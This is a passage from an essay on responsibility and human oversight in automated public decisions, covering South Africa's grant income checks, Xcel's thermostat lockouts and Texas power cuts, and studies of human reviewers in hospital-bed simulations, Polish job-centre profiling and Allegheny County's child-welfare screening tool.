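Some philosophers would object to Nomsa's treatment even if the bank check had been right about her. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that in at least some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision, even if a machine would make no mistakes. When a judge sends someone to prison, the defendant is owed both the correct sentence and a person who endorses it for him in particular, knowing what it will do to his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She connects it to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall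 calls recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. In her view, software cannot give this respect because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.

She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose something themselves, because an official who applies a rule to one person after another keeps having to consider whether the rule is right. This part of her argument fits the South African grant well. An official who had refused 20 bereaved people because they were holding funeral money would probably have begun to doubt the definition of income, and might have told a superior. With no official in that position, campaigners had to collect sworn statements from applicants and submit them to a court.

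The rest of the argument needs some adapting. Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to particular people, and she worries mainly about predictive and generative AI, which she says judges a person by statistics about others. SASSA compared a total from Nomsa's own account with a limit, though it did not ask why the money was there. SASSA also has a duty to each applicant, because the constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance and SASSA has to deliver it. It is less clear whether a grant of R370 a month is important enough for a right to a human decision, but it probably is for someone who would otherwise go hungry. Susienka wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify.

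Giving officials the power to override the software would not satisfy her. She expects they would rarely use it, because they would be under pressure to conform. They might also become moral crumple zones, as Telangana's inspectors could.

### The case against such a right

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no general justification for it. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. (Susienka lists him among the right's advocates, but his conclusion points the other way.)

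Human officials also make mistakes and have prejudices. In Telangana, officials upheld a false match that a home visit could have exposed. Twala criticised automation, but he also objected to giving SASSA's officials "unfettered discretion" over what to do when information from the bank and the databases conflicted. An official who questions Nomsa about who feeds her may not show her respect either, and she might well prefer a prompt, correct answer from a computer.

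If an official needed ten minutes for each application, the 14 million applications of March 2023 would take 2.3 million hours, or a month's work for about 14,600 people. SASSA compares income with the limit every month, so officials would have to repeat the work monthly. With fewer staff, either applicants would wait longer or officials would spend less time on each of them, and an official with one minute for Nomsa can't take much moral responsibility for the decision about her. Neither side disputed that the government had set up the grant quickly in 2020, when people needed it urgently.

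Better software could also have helped Nomsa sooner than any official. A check that counted only deposits recurring over several months would have ignored the funeral money. It would still make errors, for instance by counting the little money a sister sends each month out of kindness, which is not support under Twala's definition.

A compromise would let software approve applications but require a person to make every refusal. There were 5.7 million refusals in March 2023, which at ten minutes each would occupy about 5,900 officials for a month. Fewer officials would be needed once SASSA had repaired the checks. Susienka's argument is also strongest for refusals, since someone who gets the grant has less need to face a person. But as with Telangana's inspectors, a human check would mean little unless the official needed her own reason for each refusal.

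### What Nomsa would have needed

The regulations already provide for a human decision in Nomsa's case, since they require the minister to appoint people to an independent tribunal to decide appeals. But the members may consider only what she gave SASSA when she applied, and the application form has no place for a funeral bill. Even a sympathetic member who read her file carefully would see only that she was unemployed and had received R4,000.

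Letting her explain or send in the bill would not have been enough, because if every deposit counts as income, proof that the money paid for a funeral makes no difference. A rule that counts only regular income would also fail if nobody looks at evidence, because nobody can tell from the bank's total which kind of money it was.

| What counts as income | New evidence allowed? | Result for Nomsa |
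|---|---|---|
| Every deposit | No | refused |
| Every deposit | Yes | refused |
| Regular income only | No | refused if SASSA goes by the bank's total |
| Regular income only | Yes | approved |

The government's position in court was close to the one in the second row. It was willing to widen the appeal and accepted that some payments are neither income nor support, but it defended its broad reading of both words. Under that reading, two tribunal members with some discretion might have disagreed about whether to excuse the funeral money, even with the same papers.

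The timing of the evidence also matters. Twala pointed out that an appeal takes time, which people who need money for food don't have. Before refusing an applicant, SASSA could ask what the R4,000 that came into their account this month was for. Software can send that question, and could even accept most of the answers if officials checked a sample against receipts and dealt with the doubtful ones. Applicants like Nomsa might then never need an official, which would leave officials available for those who do.

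Nobody at SASSA could have changed the income test. The minister of social development makes the regulations, and the Treasury claims a veto over them, though Twala held that the finance minister has a say only on budget matters. Applicants could influence the definition only through politics or the courts, and a case begun in July 2023 had not produced a final ruling by November 2026. A fairer definition would also expose the shortage of money. If 13.5 million people had qualified, the 2024/25 budget would have lasted less than seven months.

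## Electricity: remote-controlled thermostats and rotating power cuts

SASSA could pay Nomsa's grant a month late, even though she badly needed it sooner. But a grid operator that runs short of electricity has minutes, sometimes seconds, to reduce somebody's supply. That is too little time for officials to check each home or for households to appeal before their power goes off. People can still control whose supply is reduced, but they have to make most of the decisions before the shortage begins.

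### Sharing out a shortage

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles per second). When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which worsens the shortage and can black out a whole region.

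Operators and utilities have several ways to bring demand down before that happens:

| Method | How demand falls | Can a household refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Customers use less because power costs more | Yes, by paying |
| Public appeal | People choose to save power | Yes |
| Remote control | The utility adjusts devices that customers have enrolled | Usually |
| Ordered cuts | Utility staff switch off whole circuits | No |
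| Automatic relays | Switches disconnect circuits when the frequency drops below a set level | No |

Engineers call the voluntary or paid reductions demand response, and the ordered and automatic cuts load shedding. Higher prices reduce household use slowly, because most households pay a rate fixed in advance, and they hurt poorer households most. In Spain, a program called BOSCO determines who gets some relief from those prices. Appeals to use less electricity depend on goodwill. Relays are the last defence, and they act too fast for anyone to intervene. A relay responds only to the grid's frequency, so any moral judgement about who loses power is made by the people who chose which circuits it disconnects.

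### The locked thermostats

On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". He had always been able to override such messages before, but this time the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

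The utility, Xcel Energy, confirmed that it had locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. All of them had joined AC Rewards, a programme that lets the company adjust their thermostats on the hottest days. They received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. Xcel has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so fewer than 2% were locked out that afternoon.

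Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioners. He said it was the first time in the programme's six years that members could not override their thermostats. He added that they had chosen to join and agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out.

Both men may be right. A contract can permit a lock without the customer noticing that term, and six years of working overrides would have taught members that they could always change the temperature. Their consent was weak because people can't weigh a risk they don't know about. It also came only from whoever signed up, though everyone in the house had to live with the temperature. Xcel could easily have addressed both problems by asking separately for permission to block the override, and by asking whether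 anyone at home was ill or very old.

### Texas in February 2021

When extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers who, unlike Xcel's members, had not agreed to let a utility limit their electricity use. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), a log of grid incidents, dates the start of the cuts to 1:23 a.m. on 15 February. It also records a public appeal to save power in Lubbock County nine hours later.

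*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the body that sets reliability standards, NERC, found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of action for more than two days, equal to nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. NAES, an energy services company, puts the deaths at 210 or more, most of them connected to the outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses worsened by the cold.

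ERCOT set the total amount of power to cut, and local utilities chose which circuits to switch off. A circuit is a line that may supply a few thousand homes. Utilities normally spare circuits that serve hospitals and other critical users, and switch off the others in turn, restoring one group after a while and then cutting the next. This works only if there are enough unprotected circuits to rotate.

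Suppose that a city has 100 circuits with equal demand. It protects 30 and reserves 25 for the automatic relays, which leaves 45 to take turns. The table shows how much of the time each circuit in the rotation would be without power:

| Cut ordered | 45 circuits take turns | 70 take turns, including those on relays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of demand | 22% of the time | 14% |
| 28% | 62% | 40% |
| 45% | 100% | 64% |

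With a 10% cut, homes can take turns losing power, so the nuisance is shared. With a 45% cut, the same homes stay without power until the emergency ends, unless the utility also switches off the circuits on relays. In Texas, the ordered cuts reached 20,000 MW, or 28% of ERCOT's peak load, and lasted nearly three days. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that utilities did have to switch off circuits meant for the relays. That weakened the last defence, because a relay can't save any power by disconnecting a circuit that is already off. In slides for state legislators, which the blogger Des reposted, ERCOT also blamed the lack of rotation on the number of circuits with critical users.

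A house on a hospital's circuit therefore kept its heating while one a street away might have had none for days, even though nobody had judged that the first family needed power more.

The lists of critical users also left out many sites that produced or moved natural gas, so utilities could cut power to the facilities that fuelled the power stations. FERC could not tell how many gas sites lost power for this reason, because the weather was causing outages at the same time. The omission was still a failure of tracking, because the cuts were meant to keep the grid running and the grid depended on some of the sites left out.

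By the night of 15 February, control room staff had few good choices left. Cutting power on that scale was terrible, but ERCOT did it to prevent a blackout of the whole state. Earlier decisions had determined who would suffer and, to a large extent, how badly. Utilities had drawn up the lists and assigned the relays, and power station owners had decided how well to protect their plants from cold. A freeze in February 2011 had already caused large outages in the region, so people had had ten years to reconsider those decisions.

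### One household among 22,000

A household that overrides its thermostat seems to take a small amount of power from everyone else. Often it takes nothing that anyone could notice. Suppose that Xcel had left the override on, that each of the 22,000 homes would save 1 kilowatt (kW), and that the grid was 20 MW short. The programme could then save 22 MW, which is 2 MW more than necessary. (The saving per home and the shortfall are invented.)

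Up to 2,000 households can opt out without causing a power cut, because the other 20,000 still save the full 20 MW. If 2,001 opt out, the saving falls to 19.999 MW and the operator has to cut somebody off. Lena, an invented member whose home is too hot, would cause that by opting out only if exactly 2,000 others did the same. If 1,500 others have opted out, she can too without causing a power cut. If 5,000 have, the grid is at least 3 MW short whatever she does. Those 5,000 households together caused the power cut, even though no single one of them could have prevented it by staying in.

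The only causal link left between Lena and the outage is therefore the possibility that her opting out triggers it. How much that matters depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Suppose she thinks any number of other opt-outs from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely. Her chance of triggering the outage is then 1 in 10,000. If the outage cuts off 3,000 homes for an hour, her opting out deprives others of an average of 0.3 home-hours, or one home's power for 18 minutes. That isn't negligible compared with an evening of comfort for her family. But if she knows that only a few hundred people ever opt out, the expected loss is practically zero, so it gives her no reason to stay hot.

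The limit on a real grid is less exact than this. Operators keep reserves and switch off whole circuits, so a shortfall of a single kilowatt would not by itself trigger a cut. But if enough people opt out, the operator still cuts power.

The lock removed even this weak connection. It also guaranteed each member that the other 21,999 would take part, which no member could do alone. A working override lets Lena control the temperature in her own rooms but gives her hardly any control over whether the neighbourhood keeps its power. If she cares about both, she might sensibly accept a lock that binds everyone, provided somebody has told her about it.

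### Responsibility without fault

If nobody's opt-out made a difference, it is hard to say who is responsible for the power cut. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that everyone who contributed is. The paper is about distributed moral actions, in which many people, and perhaps machines, do morally neutral things that together produce something good or bad. Looking for a guilty intention doesn't help in such cases. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a disaster, it does not follow that either of them meant to cause it.

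Floridi borrows from the way engineers train neural networks, which sends an error at the output back through the network to adjust each connection. He proposes to do the same with responsibility:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the network of agents whose actions caused it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome, through laws, incentives or social pressure.
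5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Each agent is fully responsible by default, however many others take part, but she can escape that responsibility by showing that she was not involved. Floridi also wants everyone to know about the scheme in advance, and to know that the others know, because people who expect to answer for the result will restrain themselves and one another.

He illustrates it with two Dutch Supreme Court rulings. The law let two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined them, the court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. The law also let three boats moor abreast on a river. When a fourth tied up, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily have moved.

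Lena resembles a cyclist because she could easily turn the setting back. Unlike cyclists, who can count to three, she can't see how many members have opted out. Even if the rule is common knowledge, it won't restrain her at the right moment unless she also knows the count. A utility could display the count on the thermostat, but that might start a rush for the last few opt-out places.

It is also unclear who belongs to the network. The shortage in Colorado came partly from heavy use of air conditioners, and most of Xcel's customers had never joined the programme. If using power that afternoon was enough to make someone responsible, a member who opted out after three hot hours would be no more responsible than a neighbour who had run his cooling at full power all day. Floridi allows responsibility to be adjusted to people's ability to avoid the harm, which would make Xcel more responsible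 than Lena. But once each party's share depends on ability, the default of full responsibility for everyone has much less effect on the result.

A deeper objection is that Floridi first links responsibility to blame and then separates them. He describes the responsible agent as answerable for the outcome, in the sense of "blameable/praisable". But when he considers the charge that this is unfair to people who intended no harm, he replies that the scheme's purpose lies in preventing evil, "not in blaming or punishing agents". These positions partly conflict. Lena may fairly object to being blamed, since nothing she did made a difference. But if she isn't blameable, calling her fully responsible seems to mean only that she should help prevent the next power cut.

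Floridi partly accepts the complaint, saying that some responsibility is tragic and unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility overlaps with liability, blameworthiness and causality, and he is free to keep some of these ideas and drop others. A duty to help prevent the next outage is worth having, and Lena could reasonably accept it. But it doesn't close a responsibility gap in the usual philosophical sense, because people who ask who wronged them want to know more than who will try to do better. Texas also doesn't need responsibility without fault. If a plant owner ignored the lesson of 2011, or a gas company never told its utility that it was critical, that was an ordinary fault, and the difficulty in assigning it is the problem of many hands.

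### Disconnecting data centres first

Unlike Lena, the owner of a large data centre can decide the outcome alone, and so can't say that switching off would have changed nothing. A data centre that draws 260 MW uses as much power as 260,000 homes would save at 1 kW each, nearly 12 times what Xcel's members could save in the example. This is a good reason to seek cuts from such customers early in a shortage, and since 2025 American legislators and regulators have begun to write this into their rules.

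Texas acted first, with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, that requires data centres and other large, non-critical users to accept disconnection when ERCOT orders cuts. The law also adds a voluntary programme for users of 75 MW or more, as Utility Dive reported. In July 2026 the state's utility commission applied the law to a planned 260 MW data centre beside a wind farm. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, the data centre must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency order and receives no payment for doing so, though ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable". The developers objected that an abrupt shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that they had voluntarily accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection.

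That is the argument Romine made about thermostats, and here it is stronger. The developers had lawyers, knew the condition and contested it in a public proceeding before the data centre opened. The commission will also have to review the terms within five years. (Large users can cause trouble by disconnecting, too. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, ERCOT warned that data centres dropping off suddenly during brief disturbances could make the grid unstable.)

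PJM (2026), the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, asked FERC in August for something similar. Its plan would let a large customer connect without enough new generation to cover its demand, but PJM would reduce the uncovered part before calling on customers already in demand-response schemes, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. On 9 October FERC rejected this part of the plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large users, T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports. FERC approved only a register of customers using 50 MW or more.

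One of its commissioners, David Rosner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but wanted state regulators to make that rule. In remarks quoted in FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, he added that such cuts should come only after voluntary demand response has run out. The order matters to people like Lena because PJM would have reduced a data centre's supply before calling on volunteers, while Rosner would call on volunteers first.

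Pennsylvania, one of PJM's states, had already begun writing its own order. *Public Utility Commission Moves to Address Data Center Impacts on Electric Reliability* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's utility commission told staff to clarify who loses power, in what order and by what criteria. The commission's tentative order of 1 October would put new large users that have not secured enough electricity among the first to lose power, and would stop utilities from listing them as critical, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections*. The commission expects to issue a final order at the end of January.

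This resembles the ruling on the four boats, which put the burden on whoever arrived last at a full mooring. An old factory that uses as much power as a newcomer contributes equally to the shortage, so FERC's worry about discrimination has some merit. The better justification for putting the burden on newcomers is that they can still choose to bring their own supply or not to come.

### Consent, overrides and votes

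Agreeing in advance is useful when everyone benefits if most people hold out, but each person is tempted to give up. It works for people who know what they have agreed to and could have declined. Xcel's programme did better at letting people decline than at making sure they knew what they had agreed to. The utility could lock members' thermostats for half an hour each June as a test, so that they learn what it is like and can leave the programme before the hot weather.

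A live override protects people from problems they didn't foresee when they signed up, such as a sick child or a broken fan. It fails if too many people use it at once, which is most likely on the days when the grid most needs the savings. With the margin in Lena's example, Xcel could have allowed 2,000 of the 22,000 possible overrides and kept them for homes with someone at risk from the heat. To do that, it would have needed to know its margin, and in an emergency it might not have.

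Neither method would have been much use in Texas. A utility switches off a whole circuit, so it can't honour one family's refusal and cut off the family next door. People on the circuit can control such a cut only collectively and in advance, by helping to decide which users to protect and how to share the outages among the rest. Pennsylvania is doing some of this. Residents have 30 days to comment on the commission's order, and a committee of elected representatives has advanced a bill that would make data centres use less electricity on the hottest and coldest days, according to WPSU's *Pa. House panel passes proposals on data center costs, utility company profits* (2026). The commission doesn't have to follow the comments, just as the transplant committee didn't have to follow the lung respondents' answers.

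A direct vote on the order of cuts would be binding, but one ballot almost never decides a vote, just as one thermostat almost never causes a blackout. Voters would gain a say over everyone's supply instead of only their own, and nobody could undo the result by pressing a button when the weather turns hot. But a majority might put a poor district at the top of the list for cuts, or refuse to protect gas plants because it dislikes gas companies. The vote would need limits, with engineers naming the sites that the grid can't run without and the law protecting people who depend on medical equipment.

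Even a good vote on who keeps power could not change which buildings share a circuit. If a hospital shares one with 2,000 homes, those homes keep their power however low voters rank them, until somebody pays for switches that can separate them from the hospital.

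## Hospital beds: experiments on the person in the loop

A grid operator has no time to review each home before a power cut, but a hospital or a job centre can have a person review the computer's answer before anyone acts on it. Engineers call this reviewer the person in the loop. Telangana's inspectors and Marta's caseworker had this role, but wrongful refusals still went out. Researchers have tried to measure what such a person contributes, both in simulations with invented patients and in public offices with real clients.

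### Sixteen patients and nine beds

In February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19, many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. The government had a protocol for such a shortage, "code black", under which doctors would choose between patients partly on non-medical grounds. Hospitals never had to use it. That month, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had 21 volunteers make such choices in a computer simulation. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*.

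The volunteers were 27 years old on average and well educated, and none worked in or studied medicine. Each played a doctor who had to place 16 patients arriving in quick succession. There were three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and everyone else had to go home. The volunteers followed a simplified version of the official guidelines, which, for example, gave some priority to health workers infected on duty. A patient who waited too long could die.

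Every volunteer first worked alone, then did three more rounds with an AI agent, in random order:

| Round | The agent | The volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | took no part | decided every case |
| Advice | gave statistics and a recommendation | decided every case |
| Division | decided the cases it received, but could hand back hard ones | assigned some cases to the agent and decided the rest |
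| Delegation | decided every case | gave instructions beforehand |

After the round in which they worked alone, the volunteers said whether a patient's age, sex, marital status and profession should count, and in which direction. The agent used their answers in the division and delegation rounds. It gave each patient one to three points for the severity of the symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four social traits. Patients with three points got an intensive care bed and those with two got a ward bed, if one was free.

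In one of the paper's examples, an unmarried 28-year-old librarian has moderate symptoms. These are worth two points, which would put him on the ward. But the volunteer prefers patients who are older, female, married or in health care. Those preferences and his low fitness take 0.8 points off his score, so the agent sends him home.

### What the division of work changed

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three measurable parts. Subjective control meant that volunteers felt in control and were content with the decisions afterwards. Normative control meant that the decisions followed the guidelines, and moral control meant that they matched the volunteer's own values.

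Only 54% of all decisions followed the guidelines, largely because there were too few beds. Compliance was highest in the division round, then the advice round. It was lower when the agent decided everything and when the volunteers worked alone, with no significant difference between those two rounds. More simulated patients survived in the advice and division rounds than in the other two.

The volunteers' own ratings of how much control they felt and how content they were with the decisions, however, did not differ significantly between the rounds. They reported a lighter moral load when the agent decided everything, but they liked that round least and found it the least believable. An earlier study with medical experts, which Van den Bosch and colleagues cite, found that people tend to distance themselves from an agent's decisions even when told to stay critical.

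The measure of moral control didn't work. Decisions showed no relation to the volunteers' stated values in any round, including the one in which they decided everything themselves. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questionnaire, which asked about values in the abstract. Similarly, the rules written by the food charity's participants in Pittsburgh didn't match their choices between pairs.

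The better results with advice and division do not prove that a person in the loop improves an AI system in general. Everyone worked alone in the first round, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. Practice is less likely to explain the poor result with delegation, because that round came in random order with the other two, but the result may reflect a crude formula more than the lack of a person. The agent gave an intensive care bed to anyone with enough points while one was free. Some volunteers seem to have looked ahead, putting a severely ill but otherwise fit patient on the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone in worse condition, which a better formula could also have done.

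Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with the guidelines is also an imprecise sign of control, because a system can follow a guideline by coincidence. An experienced ambulance nurse judged in advance which decisions complied, considering each patient separately and without knowing how many beds would be free. The volunteer who saved a bed for a later patient would therefore have broken the guidelines by the nurse's standard. The survival figures come from a simple health model that is not meant to be medically accurate.

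Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that instructing an agent beforehand contributes little to meaningful control. That may be true of a few yes-or-no questions about age and marriage, which the volunteers answered without a chance to see what their instructions would do. The committee behind the British liver formula, however, could compare 14 versions on past patients and revise its choice.

A larger experiment, in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), did find that participants rated their control higher with a version of an AI agent that made fewer decisions itself. The 72 participants supervised the agent as it searched a simulated burning building. The agent estimated the moral sensitivity of each decision, such as whether to send firefighters in after a critically injured victim. It kept the less sensitive decisions and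 passed the others to the participant, who could also take back any it had kept.

They also took back more decisions when the agent explained the possible consequences than when it listed the factors behind its choice or gave no further information. The effect was greater for more sensitive decisions. An agency could apply this cheaply by adding an on-screen warning for Marta's caseworker that the applicant may lose her home if refused. However, people who take back more decisions do not necessarily make better ones, and the participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts.

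### Measuring a person's share

Guidelines and questionnaires both leave open how far the person changed the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for this. They distinguish a person's duties, which they call role responsibility, from her actual effect on outcomes, which they call causal responsibility. A soldier who must approve every target has the full duty, but if he nearly always does what the system recommends, he may have little effect. Their model measures only the effect:

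score = uncertainty about the outcome when the automation's part is known ÷ uncertainty about the outcome when it is not

The model measures uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none.

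Imagine software that recommends a grant for half of all applicants and a refusal for the other half. Caseworkers override 5% of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Someone who doesn't know the recommendation faces one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Once she knows it, there is still a 5% chance that the caseworker decided otherwise, which leaves −(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29 bits. The caseworkers' score is 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29. Other override rates give these scores:

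| Recommendations overridden | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

A score of 0.29 means that 29% of the uncertainty remains after the software makes its recommendation. This differs from the share of outcomes the caseworkers changed, which was 5%.

The model is useful for checking vague assurances that a human is in charge. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon system and found that the person's share is often low even when she performs major functions. When the machine is very good, she can add little, and her best policy may be to follow it. Douer and Meyer assume that the person knows how reliable the system is and that both behave consistently over time, which is seldom true of a new system in a busy office.

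The lower half of the table shows what the score leaves out. A caseworker who tosses a coin for every applicant overrides about half the recommendations and scores 1, because her decisions don't depend on the software, though they don't depend on the applicants' needs either. One who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. A caseworker who checks every file thoroughly and finds that the software was right each time also scores 0.

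Two caseworkers can also have the same score but do very different work. Say that each handles 1,000 cases, of which the software gets 100 wrong, and that each overrides 100 recommendations:

| | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations reversed | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful caseworker | 80 | 20 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Random caseworker | 10 | 90 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

If their overrides go equally often in each direction, both score 0.47, even though the careful one has removed more than half of the errors and the random one has nearly doubled them. ResQu measures how strongly a person's actions affect the outcome, but not whether she responds to reasons, which is what the tracking condition requires. A high score for the American coordinators who skip patients on the kidney list would likewise show that they affect the outcome, but not that they save kidneys.

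### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer even when there is evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a flag that is wrong. Airline pilots have made errors of omission by relying on cockpit alerts instead of looking for information themselves. Telangana's inspectors made an error of commission if they refused a family for owning a car when they could have found out that it belonged to someone else.

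People can also trust a computer too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the truth, while studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts, where even the best system is often wrong. Determining whether a family owns a car is like diagnosis, while predicting whether an unemployed man will find work is a forecast. Officials in Poland rarely overrode the forecasts they received, although this reasoning suggests they might have done so often.

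### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort every unemployed person into one of three categories. Campaigners won access to the scoring rules in court, and *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, later described how the program worked. It scored answers to 24 questions, each worth up to eight points. The software took eight answers from the person's registration, and a clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. People with more than 22 points went into the second category, which gave access to the widest range of training and subsidised work. Those with more than 59 went into the third, which excluded them from most of that help but let them keep free health insurance without having to look for a job.

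Clerks could change the category, but *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they corrected fewer than 4% of the results. The ministry had originally set the scoring to put about 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. With those shares, a correction rate of 4% gives a ResQu score of at most 0.21.

Apart from any automation bias, the clerks had practical reasons not to intervene. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded every change and required the clerk to type a justification, while accepting the result required none. Unemployed people could not appeal, so a clerk who left a doubtful category alone would not have to defend it to them. Changing the category might also have achieved little, because places were scarce. In 2011, before the program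 existed, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people received any such help.

It is less likely that the clerks agreed with the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres called the profiling useless and 80% wanted it changed. But a clerk who thinks a system is useless will not necessarily correct it, and may be less willing to spend time on it.

The correction rate also understates what the clerks did, because they sometimes entered answers that would produce the category they wanted. For example, a man with 58 points from the other 23 questions might tell the clerk that he has come for health insurance and, if possible, a training course. If she records insurance as his main reason for registering, he gets four more points and falls into the third category, but if she records the course, he gets none and stays in the second. Neither answer shows up as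 an override, and a ResQu score that treated the questionnaire as part of the automation would not count her choice.

A clerk who alters an answer to help someone exercises moral agency, but nobody can review the decision because it is recorded as data. A less sympathetic colleague can use the same method to exclude people. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish program, criticises research that explains deference mainly by limits of the human mind. It finds that policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology all affect how well front-line officials can oversee a system. The government withdrew the program in 2019, after the national audit office called exclusion from help discriminatory and the constitutional court ruled against the program's legal basis.

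### A child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected a computer's results much more often, and a technical fault made it possible to check whether they rejected the right ones. The county has too few investigators to follow up every report of suspected child abuse or neglect, so hotline workers choose which families someone will visit. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20 by predicting whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of placement was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed her supervisor's approval to decline it.

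The county later found that the tool had been working from some incorrect data, often because a database had returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for reports up to December 2017 and compared them with what the workers had seen:

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory", label wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
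| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk ones, so they had not simply ignored it. They also did not follow it blindly. When the tool should have labelled a case mandatory, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

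The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a welfare case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, and noticeably discounted them only at the top of the scale. They still sent investigators to 57% of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory", although what the caller had said may have justified some of those visits.

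A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, whether or not it reflected the child's actual risk. The workers may not have noticed any errors. They could have formed their own view of the risk from the call and the family's records, and given the score only some weight. That would produce the same figures, and it may be a better kind of control than spotting faulty scores, because it also works when nobody suspects a fault.

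Letting people override a score can also lead to unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In their own study of Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the workers' response to the tool had widened racial gaps in investigations. An agency that counts overrides should therefore also record whom they help and harm.

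### Conditions for an effective check

The two offices can't be compared by override rate alone, because a Polish result was the decision unless a clerk changed it, while the hotline score was one of several things a worker had to weigh. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring the competence and authority to change an output. Allegheny County's experience suggests that people also need independent information and time to correct a machine, and the Polish case suggests that they must be able to disagree without being penalized.

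The evidence for these conditions is uneven:

| Condition | Tested in an experiment | Inferred from real offices |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | No. The firefighting study varied only what the agent itself explained | Hotline workers heard the call and could read the original records |
| Time | Yes, in other fields, where time pressure may increase reliance on the system | Hotline workers had time to inspect the records |
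| Authority | Yes, in the hospital and firefighting simulations | Hotline workers could reject most scores on their own |
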